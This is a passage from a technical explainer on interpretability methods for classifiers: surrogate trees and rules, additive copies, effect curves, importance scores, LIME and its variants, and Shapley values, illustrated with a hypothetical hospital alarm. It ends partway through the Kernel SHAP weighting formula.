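| Stress in English words | 87.2% | 83.9% | 80.9% | 91.0% | 26.2 | 68.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.4% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 11.7 | 105.5 |
| Telephone faults | 65.3% | 63.3% | 60.7% | 89.3% | 9.5 | 26.3 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 91.3% | 89.7% | 96.8% | 11.5 | 29.7 |

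The extracted trees predicted the true outcomes better than the direct trees in all six tasks. In Eshbaugh's insurance result, by contrast, a model fitted directly to the costs beat the surrogate. But Craven picked tasks on which networks outperform trees, so the table isn't evidence that extraction generally improves accuracy. The promoter trees are also harder to read than a count of 12 questions suggests, because those questions contain over 100 conditions. Guidotti and colleagues call size a rough approximation to how well people can understand a model, but counting questions and counting conditions, both reasonable measures of size, give very different results here.

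Craven then removed parts of the algorithm to see which ones mattered. Without the extra queries, fidelity on test records often fell as the trees for heart disease and promoters grew. A score on the training records would not reveal this overfitting. Drawing queries evenly over all possible inputs lowered fidelity considerably in three tasks. On telephone faults, though, TREPAN did considerably better with no extra queries. The features in that task depend on one another, and drawing them separately produced misleading records. The node-by-node estimates in step 3 were meant to reduce this problem, but they made almost no difference in any task.

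Some disagreements between a surrogate and its classifier matter less than others. Craven also extracted a four-question tree from a network that controlled lifts, and the tree chose the same action as the network about 90% of the time. Most of the disagreements came when the network rated stopping and continuing about equally. Its ratings estimated how much waiting would follow each action, so either choice was nearly as good. The alarm's surrogate also fails on close calls, for patients who score 0.5 against a threshold of 0.55. But the alarm's score does not measure what happens to a patient whom no doctor visits, so a score near the threshold does not show that the error is harmless.

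### Why different trees fit equally well

The rules "alarm if oxygen is low" and "alarm if oxygen is low and the patient is over 70" both have 94% fidelity. The first is wrong about low-oxygen patients under 70 on the fixed scanner, and the second is wrong about those on the portable one. The two rules make opposite predictions for every low-oxygen patient under 70, and an operator can't use fidelity to choose between them.

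Two trees can reproduce every one of the alarm's labels and still differ, because after oxygen either the scanner or age can come second. Guidotti and colleagues note that a feature's position in a tree is a clue to its importance. For the alarm, that position depends partly on chance. Age would have a higher gain than the scanner, and so come second, in roughly a quarter of random samples of 50 patients but only about 2% of samples of 1,000.

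*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* measured the same instability on a random forest that predicted diabetes risk from 384 features. Its extraction method fits a mixture of bell curves to the records, then draws new inputs from that mixture at each node of the tree, restricted to those that match the answers leading there. Each bell curve treats the features as independent, but a mixture of several can preserve some of the links between them. The researchers prove that, with enough samples, the tree settles on the one that unlimited queries would produce, provided that no two questions are exactly tied, but in practice it settles slowly. Two trees extracted with 2,000 samples per node had the same question at 52% of corresponding nodes on average, and 20,000 samples raised this to 67%. For an older method that also generated new data, the figures were 22% and 25%. The new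 method's trees had higher fidelity than those from CART, a standard tree learner, on all 12 additional problems tested. Even so, a reader who sees one such tree should treat an individual question as a lead to check with further queries.

When features are correlated, even more surrogates can match the classifier. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that a surrogate with perfect fidelity can still mislead people about whether to trust a classifier. Suppose again that the portable scanner goes to every intensive care patient and to nobody else. Then the rule "alarm if oxygen is low and the patient is either over 70 or in intensive care" matches the alarm on every patient. The rule seems medically sound, but it doesn't show that the alarm relies on the scanner.

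Their more general theorem shows when this is possible. Call a feature prohibited if users would object to it, as they might to race in a bail decision. A readable surrogate can omit the prohibited features and still satisfy users if

a + 2r + s ≤ t

Here a is the best readable surrogate's disagreement with the classifier, and r is the disagreement between that classifier and the best one that doesn't use the prohibited features. s is the extra disagreement from also keeping those features out of a readable copy of that second classifier, and t is the most disagreement users will tolerate. In the intensive care example, a, r and s are all zero. Lakkaraju and Bastani needed only small changes to an existing rule-fitting method to produce such surrogates deliberately. They removed every candidate rule that contained a prohibited feature and added a reward for features that users like to see.

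### Rule sets and additive copies

A tree sends each case to exactly one leaf. Rules are more flexible, but two of them can give the same case different labels. Ordering the rules in a list settles these conflicts, but each rule then applies only when no earlier rule matches. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* reports a test with 46 graduate students that included a question about which parts of the diabetes surrogate mattered for a particular group of patients. 91% answered correctly using a tree, compared with 65% using a rule list.

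Lakkaraju and Caruana (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, organise the rules by subgroup. Their method, BETA, produces an outer condition that picks out a group of cases and inner rules for that group. For the alarm, with age as the outer condition, the result could be:

- Over 70: alarm if oxygen is low.
- 70 or under: alarm if oxygen is low and the scanner is portable.

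This copy is exact, and a nurse on a ward of younger patients needs to read only the second line. The user can choose which features the outer conditions use.

BETA collects combinations of conditions that are common in the data, then searches for the set of rules R that maximises

λ₁f₁(R) + λ₂f₂(R) + λ₃f₃(R) + λ₄f₄(R) + λ₅f₅(R)

The five terms reward a small number of conditions, little repetition of features between outer and inner conditions, little overlap between rules, coverage of many cases, and agreement with the classifier. The weights λ set their relative importance, and the user caps the number of rules, their length and the number of subgroups. Finding the best set of rules is NP-hard, and BETA's search is guaranteed to reach only about a fifth of the best possible total. Agreement is only one of the five terms, so this guarantee is little evidence of fidelity.

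On health records of about 33,000 people, BETA used only five subgroups to describe a neural network for diagnosing depression, and its description agreed with the network about 85% of the time. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the network gave each label. In an online study with 33 participants, people answered 94.5% of questions correctly with BETA's rules, compared with 89.2% and 83.7% for two other rule formats. When the researchers matched the subgroups to each question, a further 11 participants reached 98.3% and took half the time. The questions were about what the rules implied, so the study tested whether people could read the rules, not whether the rules were true of the network.

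An additive surrogate has no rules. It gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

surrogate score = c + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + hₘ(xₘ)

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, fit such a model to a neural network's outputs and call the curves feature shapes. They convey more than a single importance number, because a reader can see where an effect rises, levels off or reverses. For the example alarm, the additive model with the smallest average squared error is

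surrogate score = 0.07 + 0.55 O + 0.1 A + 0.06 S

The copy's skill on the score is 0.93, but at the alarm's threshold it gives the same labels as "alarm if oxygen is low". The scanner appears this time, but its effect of 0.06 is wrong for every patient. An extra term for oxygen and scanner together would make the copy exact. With 30 features, however, there are 435 such pairs, and a copy with many of them is no longer easy to read. Stronger tools have not removed this trade-off between accuracy and readability, as Liu and Yang's stroke formulas are accurate but very long.

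### Effect curves

Effect curves come straight from the classifier's own outputs. Take one patient, keep everything about them fixed except one feature, and record the score as that feature changes. This is the patient's *individual conditional expectation* curve. If rᵢ stands for the rest of patient i's record, then

individual curve: ICEᵢ(v) = b(v, rᵢ)

partial dependence: PD(v) = average of b(v, rᵢ) over all patients

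The *partial dependence* curve is simply the average of the individual ones. Computing it for 20 values and 1,000 patients takes 20,000 queries.

For the alarm's scanner, partial dependence is the rise of 0.06 in the average score. The individual curves show that this average combines a rise of 0.3 for one patient in five with no change for the others. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (Islam, Eberle and colleagues, 2021), which applies these methods to mortgage defaults, recommends drawing the two kinds of curve together but warns that a chart with many individual lines becomes unreadable.

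Individual curves reveal that patients differ but not why. An analyst could colour the lines by oxygen level and see the pattern at once, if they thought to try oxygen. Friedman's H-statistic can help find the right pair of features. It compares the partial dependence of two features varied together with the sum of their separate curves, after shifting every curve to average zero:

H² = average of (PD_jk − PD_j − PD_k)² ÷ average of PD_jk²

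For oxygen and the scanner, H² is 0.0036 ÷ 0.0529, or 0.07. It is zero for any pair that includes age. In the mortgage example, a related score for each feature showed that the outstanding loan balance interacted most with the other features and the credit score least. Islam and colleagues note that the calculation takes a lot of computation and that its results vary from one sample to the next.

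### Importance scores

An importance score reduces a feature's role to one number. *Permutation importance* shuffles the feature's values among the cases, which breaks its link to everything else, and measures how much worse the classifier becomes:

importance = error after shuffling − error before shuffling

Suppose, as before, that the patients who need a doctor are exactly those with low oxygen. The alarm misses 6% of all patients. After someone shuffles the scanner values, it still misses 6%, although they are not all the same people. The scanner's standard importance score is therefore zero, and the alarm's strangest behaviour goes undetected because it causes as many misses before the shuffle as after it. An investigator who wants to know what the classifier responds to should instead count how many labels change. Shuffling the scanner values changes 6% of all labels.

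*Variance-based sensitivity* asks how much of the variation in the score comes from each feature. There are two versions:

first-order share = variance of the average score for each value of the feature ÷ variance of the score

total share = average variance left when only that feature varies ÷ variance of the score

The first-order share counts only what the feature does by itself. The total share includes its interactions with other features.

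| Measure | Low oxygen | Over 70 | Portable scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect on the score | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Effects on individual patients | 0.4 or 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 or 0.3 |
| Labels changed by shuffling | 22.4% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| Rise in error after shuffling (percentage points) | 22.4 | 0 | 0 |
| First-order share | 87.5% | 4.3% | 1.6% |
| Total share | 94.0% | 4.3% | 8.1% |

Oxygen ranks first on every measure, but the order after that varies. The scanner ranks below age on average effect and first-order share, but above it on changed labels and total share. A gap between a feature's first-order and total shares is a useful sign that its effect depends on other features, but it doesn't show which patients are affected.

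A tree extracted from the diabetes forest showed that, among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the forest rated people as low risk if they had certain apparently unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had seen a doctor recently and perhaps received advice that lowered their risk. The records were consistent with this, since patients in the same group with no previous visits had a higher risk than those with one. None of the diagnoses in that part of the tree was among the forest's 40 most important features by a standard score. A score that averages over all patients can understate features that matter within a subgroup. Abdominal pain, for example, had a correlation of only 0.008 with high risk across all patients, but −0.098 within the group.

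### When features move together

Partial dependence and permutation importance both put one patient's value for a feature into another patient's record. When features are closely linked, this creates impossible inputs, and the classifier's behaviour on them can dominate the result.

Suppose a different classifier takes two oxygen readings, one from the finger and one from the ear. The two always agree, and patients' readings are spread evenly between 70 and 100. The score is

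score = 0.01 × (100 − finger reading), plus 0.5 if the readings differ by more than 10

The second part never applies to a real patient, so the ear reading never affects a real patient's score. Yet its partial dependence is 0.48 at a reading of 70, 0.32 at 85 and 0.48 again at 100. The curve comes entirely from impossible pairs of readings. Shuffling the ear readings raises the scores of 44% of patients by 0.5, so permutation importance also makes the ear sensor look important.

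*Accumulated local effects* avoid most of these pairs by moving each patient only a short distance. The analyst divides the feature's range into narrow intervals with edges z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on. For each interval, they take only the patients whose real values lie in it, move them from the lower edge to the upper one, and average the change:

step k = average of b(zₖ, rᵢ) − b(zₖ₋₁, rᵢ) over the patients in interval k

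The curve at any value is the sum of the steps up to that value, usually shifted so that the curve averages zero. With intervals one point wide, the method moves the ear reading from 84 to 85 for a patient whose readings are both 84.3. Because the sensors never differ by as much as 10 points, every step is zero and the ear's curve is flat. The finger's curve falls by 0.01 per point, as it should.

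The repair doesn't work for yes/no features, because they can't be changed by a small amount. In the hospital that gives portable scans only to low-oxygen patients, switching the scanner creates patients the hospital never sees. The accumulated effect then equals the partial dependence, so it still differs between the two score formulas that fit all the real patients equally well.

Accumulated effects are also averages, so in the original hospital the scanner's effect is still 0.06 and the low-oxygen patients remain hidden. The curve also doesn't describe what would happen to any one person. If a score is the product of two features that are always equal, raising one feature alone gives a straight line for each patient, but the accumulated curve bends upwards because its later steps come from patients whose other feature is higher. Islam and colleagues advise that when two features are strongly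 correlated, only a plot that changes both together makes sense.

Correlation distorts the variance shares differently. Over real patients, each sensor has a first-order share of 100%, because either reading alone predicts the score exactly, but a total share of zero, because neither reading can vary while the other stays fixed. The restricted shuffle that Borgonovo and colleagues proposed also gives both sensors an importance of zero, because it leaves identical sensors untouched. To find out which sensor the classifier relies on, the analyst has to submit readings that differ between the two. Small differences are safer because they are less likely to trigger behaviour that no patient will encounter.

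## Explaining one decision with a local linear model

A doctor who wants to know why the alarm sounded for one patient needs an explanation of only that decision. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around a single case. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME on the reasoning that a classifier too complicated to describe as a whole may still be approximately linear in a small region. The explanation depends largely on how the investigator defines that region.

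### How LIME works

LIME describes the case in parts that a person can recognise, whatever features the classifier itself uses. In a text the parts are words, in an image they are patches of similar pixels, and in a patient's record they are statements such as "oxygen is low". A part has the value 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent, so the case itself is a row of ones. The method then goes as follows:

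1. Make altered copies (perturbations) of the case by switching off randomly chosen parts.
2. Turn each copy back into an input that the classifier accepts, and query the classifier.
3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
4. Choose at most K parts to appear in the explanation.
5. Fit a linear model to the scores, using only those parts and the weights from step 3, and show its coefficients to the user.

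Formally, the explanation of an input x is the model g, out of a family G of readable models, that minimises

L(b, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

The first term measures how badly g matches the classifier b near x, and the second penalises complexity. For linear models, Ribeiro and colleagues use

L = sum over all copies of πₓ(z) × (b(z) − g(z′))²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² ÷ σ²)

Here z is an altered copy, z′ is the same copy written as zeros and ones, and D is a distance. The kernel width σ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance from x. The penalty Ω is zero for a model with up to K non-zero coefficients and infinite beyond that. Finding the best K parts would take too long, so the researchers select parts with the Lasso, a form of regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero, and then refit the coefficients by least squares.

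"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tests the method on logistic models and decision trees trained on product reviews. Each model used at most ten words for any prediction, so the words that mattered were known, and LIME's explanations recovered over 90% of them. Removing words one at a time worked much less well on the trees, because a single removal often changes nothing. The test shows that LIME can find the relevant features when there are few of them, but not that the coefficients have the right size.

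LIME can also expose a bad classifier. One classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME's explanations featured words such as "Posting", which comes from the message header. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier was only 57.3% accurate. Another classifier, used in a user test, distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow behind them.

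SP-LIME gives an overview of a classifier by selecting a few cases whose explanations complement one another. It scores each feature by the square root of its total absolute weight across all explanations, then repeatedly picks the case that adds the most to the total score of the features covered. This method is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

Ribeiro and colleagues identify two limits of their method. The parts may not capture what the classifier responds to. For example, if it labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", removing patches will not reveal the rule. The classifier may also be far from linear even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the classifier's outputs on the altered copies and showing the user the result.

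### The alarm in two neighbourhoods

Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.9 to a 75-year-old patient with low oxygen and a portable scan. An investigator makes copies of the patient's record, keeping each of these three features with probability p and switching it off otherwise, then fits a linear model to the copies' scores with all copies weighted equally. Because the features vary independently, each coefficient is the average score of the copies that have the feature minus the average score of those that don't.

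For age the difference is always 0.1. The scanner adds 0.3 to a copy with low oxygen and nothing to any other copy, and a share p of the copies have low oxygen. By the same reasoning, low oxygen adds 0.4 to every copy and a further 0.3 to the share p with a portable scan. So

weight of low oxygen = 0.4 + 0.3p

weight of age over 70 = 0.1

weight of portable scanner = 0.3p

| Chance of keeping each feature | Low oxygen | Over 70 | Portable scanner | Skill on such copies |
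|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.98 |

The scanner's apparent importance nearly doubles, although the classifier has not changed. Both lines fit their own copies well, so the skill figures don't reveal the problem. The importance changes because no weighted sum can reproduce the O × S term. Least squares splits that term between the two features in proportions that depend on which combinations the copies contain. If the alarm's score were a plain weighted sum, the coefficients would be the same at every p. Fitting the line in two neighbourhoods is therefore a quick check for linearity. If the coefficients differ by more than sampling noise, the classifier is not linear there.

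Choosing p amounts to choosing LIME's kernel width. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, study the version of LIME that makes every combination of parts equally likely and then weights copies by how many parts they lack. They prove that it has the same solution as keeping each part with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−1 ÷ σ²))

and weighting all copies equally. A very wide kernel corresponds to p = 0.5, and p = 0.9 to a width of about 0.67. As the width shrinks, p approaches 1 and the scanner's weight approaches 0.3, which is exactly how much this patient's score would fall on the fixed scanner.

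The choice of neighbourhood should depend on the question. A doctor asking about this patient needs the narrow one, because half the copies in the wide one have normal oxygen and give no information about the scanner. But the coefficients from the narrow neighbourhood don't divide up the score. At p = 0.9 they add up to 1.04, while the patient's score is only 0.8 above that of someone with none of the three features, because the interaction is largely counted twice. At p = 0.5 the coefficients happen to add up to exactly 0.8.

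If the alarm returns only labels, narrowing the neighbourhood has the opposite effect and lowers the scanner's weight. The scanner then changes the label only for copies with low oxygen and an age of 70 or under, so its weight is p × (1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.09 at p = 0.9. Both results are correct. The scanner adds 0.3 to this patient's score, but the alarm would have sounded on either scanner because the patient is over 70. An explanation should specify whether it concerns the score or the label.

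### What the coefficients estimate

*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives the values that LIME's coefficients approach as the number of copies grows, for a simplified version of LIME that works on tables of numbers. If the classifier's score is linear, each coefficient is proportional to the true one, but the constant of proportionality differs between features. For the function 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight further features that it ignores, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, and zero for the rest. The two nonzero coefficients belong to the right features, but they make the first look almost three times as strong as the second, when their true effects are equal in size. Reducing the kernel width from 1 to 0.53 removed the second feature from the explanation. The paper also proves that the surrogate's prediction for the explained case generally has an error that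 more copies do not remove.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, turned to the software that people actually use. By default, it cuts each numerical feature into four bins with equal numbers of training records. To make a copy, it picks a bin at random for each feature and then a value inside that bin. A feature counts as "present" if the copy is in the same bin as the case. The default kernel is so wide that a copy differing in every feature still has about half the weight of a full match. If all copies had equal weight, each coefficient would converge to

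weight = average score in the case's bin − average score in the other bins

with every other feature varying over its whole range. This is closer to partial dependence than to a description of one patient's surroundings. Any two patients who fall into the same bins also get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if their scores differ.

The number of bins can also change the explanation. Suppose a score is 0.01 × (100 − oxygen reading), and readings are spread evenly between 70 and 100. With four bins, a reading of 84 gets a weight of +0.05 and a reading of 86 gets −0.05. With five bins, both readings fall in the middle bin. The average score there equals the average across the other bins, so the weight is zero. Garreau and von Luxburg found the same effect in a linear model with ten features, where going from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero. On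 a non-linear model of wine quality, changing the kernel width reversed a coefficient's sign.

They also prove that a feature the classifier never uses gets a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. This guarantee does not cover a feature that affects other cases but not the one being explained. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, show that LIME can give such a feature a nonzero weight even when all features are independent and the calculation is exact. This happens when LIME explains the alarm's score for a 75-year-old with normal oxygen and a portable scan. Changing the scanner does not change this patient's score, but some of the altered copies have low oxygen, and the scanner does affect their scores. LIME therefore gives the scanner a weight of 0.3 × (1 − p), or 0.15 at p = 0.5.

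An alternative, R-LOCO, measures for each record how much worse the prediction becomes without each feature. It groups records with similar results and explains a new case with the average results of its nearest group. For the alarm, a good grouping would separate patients with low oxygen from the rest. The method depends on finding such groups, and every patient in a group gets the same explanation.

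The default software would also mislead about the original patient, the 75-year-old with all three features. It samples yes/no features at their frequency in the training data, so only 20% of copies have low oxygen, or about 24% after weighting. The scanner's weight is 0.07, close to its hospital-wide average effect of 0.06 and below the 0.10 for age. An explanation limited to two features would include oxygen and age but omit the scanner, which adds 0.3 to this patient's score.

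### Instability and the newer variants

LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same case can give different explanations. Tan, Tian and Li explained one image twice with 16,384 copies each time, and the similarity of the two results was below 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They attribute this to the default width for images, 0.25. At that width, a copy of a 20-patch image has a weight of about 10⁻⁷ if one patch is missing and about 10⁻⁷⁰ if half are missing. Only about one random copy in 50,000 has at most one patch missing. The total weight is therefore so small that the regularisation term, a penalty that pulls all coefficients towards zero, largely determines the fit.

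Their remedy is to draw copies with probability p directly and drop the weights, which gives the same answer in the limit but needs far fewer copies. The width still matters, because at a width of 0.25 the formula for p removes a given patch only about once in nine million copies. Almost every copy would then be identical to the original, and runs could agree even though they contained no information about individual patches. Another of their variants adds small random changes to the case itself, so the result no longer depends on what replaces a missing patch.

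How unstable LIME looks depends on the measure. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) defines consistency as the average rank correlation between all pairs of runs. *Inpainting Insights* reports ten runs on each of 100 images and compares how they rank the ten patches with the largest average weights. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.889 for LIME and lower, at 0.852 and 0.723, for two variants that fill in removed patches realistically. *ABLE* (2025) sets a stricter standard by also requiring that slight noise in the case itself not change the explanation much.

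Perfect stability is easy to achieve by removing random sampling, but the line may still fit the classifier poorly. DLIME, an older variant, groups the training records into clusters and fits the line to the cluster nearest the case. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) reports that DLIME had a stability of 1.000 on all eight datasets, but its fit to the classifier ranged from 0.26 to 0.76. Other variants use prior assumptions to steady the coefficients (BayLIME) or search for a kernel width that balances fit against stability (OptiLIME).

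Most of these variants keep the straight line. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos replace it with a neural decision tree. They first fit an ordinary tree to the altered copies, then turn each yes/no question into a gradual transition,

tanh(γ × (feature value − threshold))

where a larger γ makes the transition sharper. Finally they adjust all thresholds and leaf values together to reduce LIME's weighted error. They tested the method on neural networks with four hidden layers. Fit in the table is R², and stability is the average similarity between the explanations from repeated runs.

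| Data | Fit, line | Fit, ordinary tree | Fit, neural tree | Stability, line | Stability, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Californian house prices | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| House prices in Ames, Iowa | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The neural tree fitted better than the linear model and the ordinary tree on seven of the eight datasets, all except Ames. In a further test, the linear model's R² often fell below 0.2 once the network had three or more hidden layers. These are large gains, but the researchers measured fit on perturbed inputs, which may not resemble real cases nearby. The neural tree is also harder to read than it looks, because its gradual transitions send a case down more than one path, and the rules along any one path don't fully account for the output. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos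 suggest that less stable explanations may increase the chance of finding a faithful one, but that is little help to an operator who sees only one run.

For the alarm, an ordinary decision tree with three splits would reproduce every score exactly, whatever the neighbourhood. The choice of p would matter again if someone reduced the tree to one importance number per feature.

### Burger's three experiments

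Burger's November 2026 study distinguishes three problems that a local surrogate can have. It can fit the classifier poorly near the case, the altered copies of the case used to fit it can be impossible, and its coefficients can depend on how those copies are sampled.

The sharp fall in skill near the explained inputs occurred in the first experiment. Its network had learned to separate 2,000 artificial points arranged in two interlocking half-moons, and it gave each of the 50 explained inputs a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. Around each input, a logistic surrogate was fitted to 3,000 random points and tested on 4,500 new ones.

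| Distance from the explained input | Share of test points | Squared disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 |
| all | 100% | 0.054 |

The surrogates disagreed with the network twice as much near the explained input as they did overall, because the overall figure mostly reflects distant points. At the input itself, the surrogate's probability differed from the network's by 0.19 on average. Fitting the surrogates to the network's probabilities instead of its labels made almost no difference. Unlike LIME, these surrogates did not give nearby points extra weight, and Burger chose inputs on the boundary between the two labels, so the gap may be a different size for LIME in ordinary use.

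In the second experiment, Burger took pairs of measurements from breast cancer records and counted how many of the generated copies were unusual, meaning further from real records than about 90% of real points are. For tumour radius and perimeter, which are almost perfectly correlated, 66.4% of copies were unusual when Burger varied the two independently, compared with 11.7% when the random changes kept the correlation. For radius and texture, which are only weakly related, the figures were 7.5% and 7.3%.

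In the test where about 73% of generated inputs were physically impossible, the rate was almost the same whether or not the Gaussian noise preserved the correlations. The test used five numerical features from American census data, with 5,000 copies for each of 250 people. If a person's capital gains and capital losses are both zero, independent noise makes each one negative half the time, so at least one is negative in 75% of copies.

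LIME's own sampler broke physical constraints in only 0.2% of records, but in a different test that left out the two money features responsible for most of the earlier violations. That test used only age, weekly hours and four categorical features such as occupation, so the low figure is not evidence that LIME's sampler is safer. Nearly all the records it generated had fractional ages or hours, which is harmless in itself, and 4.5% broke the survey's rules on age and working hours.

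The third experiment measured how much the sampling changes the explanation. The classifier was a random forest using those six features, and Burger explained its output for 250 people. For each person, Burger fitted the reference explanation to 1,500 records resampled from the 150 most similar real ones. Burger then changed how the records were generated but kept LIME's weighting and fitting procedure, and tested every surrogate on the same 50 held-out real neighbours.

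| Source of the records | Top-ranked feature changed | Squared disagreement | Unusual records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real neighbours (reference) | – | 0.0064 | 4.2% |
| Real neighbours, drawn again | 8.0% | 0.0064 | 4.2% |
| Numerical features shuffled | 16.4% | 0.0064 | 4.4% |
| Categories shuffled | 17.6% | 0.0066 | 4.8% |
| All features shuffled | 20.4% | 0.0066 | 4.8% |
| LIME's own sampler | 90.0% | 0.0172 | 35.9% |

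Shuffling changed the top-ranked feature for up to a fifth of the people, but the surrogates matched the forest about as well as before. As with the two lines for the alarm, a good fit does not show which coefficients to believe. Redrawing the samples without shuffling changed the top feature in 8% of cases, so ordinary sampling noise accounts for that amount of the variation.

LIME's own sampler had a larger effect, but the result is harder to interpret. Burger cautions that this sampler differs from the reference in how widely it samples, which population it draws on, which values it can produce, and whether it keeps features together. The experiment does not separate the effects of these differences. Breaking the links between features probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because shuffling all the features among similar people had a much smaller one. A changed ranking also doesn't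 show which ranking was right. However, LIME's version matched the forest less well on real neighbours in all ten splits of the data, so the resampled records were the better choice here for a question about people similar to the one explained.

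## Dividing one decision among the features with Shapley values

Shapley values give each feature an attribution, a number for its share in one of the classifier's outputs. The attributions sum to the difference between the case's score and a reference score. LIME's coefficients need not add up to any particular total, so a reader can't treat them as portions of a score. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the values in the early 1950s as part of cooperative game theory, which studies how a group should divide what its members earn together. Much of the trouble with applying them to classifiers comes from choosing the reference score.

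### The Shapley value and its axioms

A game has m players and a function v that gives a value to every group of them. Suppose the players arrive one at a time, and each receives the amount by which their arrival raises the group's value. This depends on who came before, so Shapley's rule averages over all possible orders:

share of i = average over all orders of [v(players before i, plus i) − v(players before i)]

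Many orders put the same players before i. Grouping them gives the usual formula, in which |S| is the number of players in group S:

share of i = sum over all S without i of [|S|! × (m − |S| − 1)! ÷ m!] × [v(S plus i) − v(S)]

Shapley proved that no other rule has all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the full group minus the value of the empty one.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
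- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any group gets zero.
- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two games, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two.

The proof assumes that v is fixed. A classifier doesn't come with such a function, so the investigator has to choose one without guidance from the axioms.

### Turning a classifier into a game

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) gave the approach its usual name, SHAP. They showed that six existing methods, including LIME, explain a score as a constant plus one number per feature. Among explanations of this form, only Shapley values have three properties together: the constant and the numbers add up to exactly the case's score, absent features get zero, and the numbers are consistent. Consistency means that if the classifier changes so that a feature contributes at least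 as much as before, whichever other features are present, the feature's number does not fall.

In SHAP the players are the features, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are known. Most classifiers can't accept a record with blanks, so the investigator has to fill in the absent features from a baseline, a reference input or set of inputs. With a single reference input r,

v(S) = b(the case's values for S, r's values for the rest)

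Take the example alarm's 75-year-old patient with low oxygen and a portable scan, who scores 0.9, and a baseline with all three features off, which scores 0.1. There are six orders in which the features can arrive:

| Order | Low oxygen | Over 70 | Portable scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| O, A, S | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| O, S, A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| A, O, S | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| A, S, O | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
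| S, O, A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| S, A, O | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Oxygen and the scanner together add 0.3 beyond their separate effects. In any given order, the feature added second is credited with all of that 0.3, so averaging over all the orders gives each feature half of it.

An all-zero baseline isn't neutral, because the shares depend on how the features are coded. Suppose the hospital's software had recorded "fixed scanner used" instead of "portable scanner used", and the alarm still gave each patient the same score as before. A zero would then mean a portable scan, so the patient would match the baseline on that feature. The scanner's share would drop from 0.15 to zero, and oxygen's would rise to 0.70.

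A common alternative fills in the absent features from records of real patients and averages the results:

v(S) = average of b(the case's values for S, r's values for the rest) over all patients r

| Baseline | Baseline score | Low oxygen | Over 70 | Portable scanner | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features off | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Patient population | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
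| Same patient, fixed scanner | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

An operator who subtracted the scanner's share from 0.9 would expect this patient to score 0.75 on the fixed scanner using the first row, or 0.81 using the second, but the actual score would be 0.6. The shares in those rows correctly divide the difference between the patient's score and the baseline among the features, but they don't measure how the score would change on the fixed scanner. The third row does, and calculating it takes only two queries and doesn't require game theory.

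*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists other baselines in use, including the average of all records and, for images, a blurred copy. The best choice is usually the alternative case the person asking has in mind.

### Estimating the shares

The exact formula requires v for every subset of the features. Each feature is either in a subset or not, so m features have 2ᵐ subsets. The alarm has only eight subsets, but a classifier with 30 features has about 1.07 billion, and with a baseline of 100 patients, each subset can take 100 queries.

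Permutation sampling avoids this by averaging over randomly chosen orders. For each order, the investigator starts from the baseline, switches the features to the patient's values one at a time, and records how the score changes. One order takes m + 1 queries and gives an estimate for every feature. For the alarm's scanner, the recorded change is 0.3 in half the orders and 0 in the rest, so an estimate from 100 random orders has a standard error of 0.015. With 30 features and a single baseline input, 100 orders take 3,100 queries.

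The investigator can easily make this much more accurate by pairing each order with its reverse. In the alarm, the order O, A, S gives 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, and S, A, O gives 0.7, 0.1 and 0. Averaging each feature's two values gives its exact share, because the features interact only in pairs and each pair appears once each way round.

Lundberg and Lee's own estimator, Kernel SHAP, fits a line much as LIME does. It treats each subset as a copy of the case with the missing features set to the baseline, and weights it by

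weight of S = (m − 1) ÷ (number of subsets of that size × |S| × (m − |S|))

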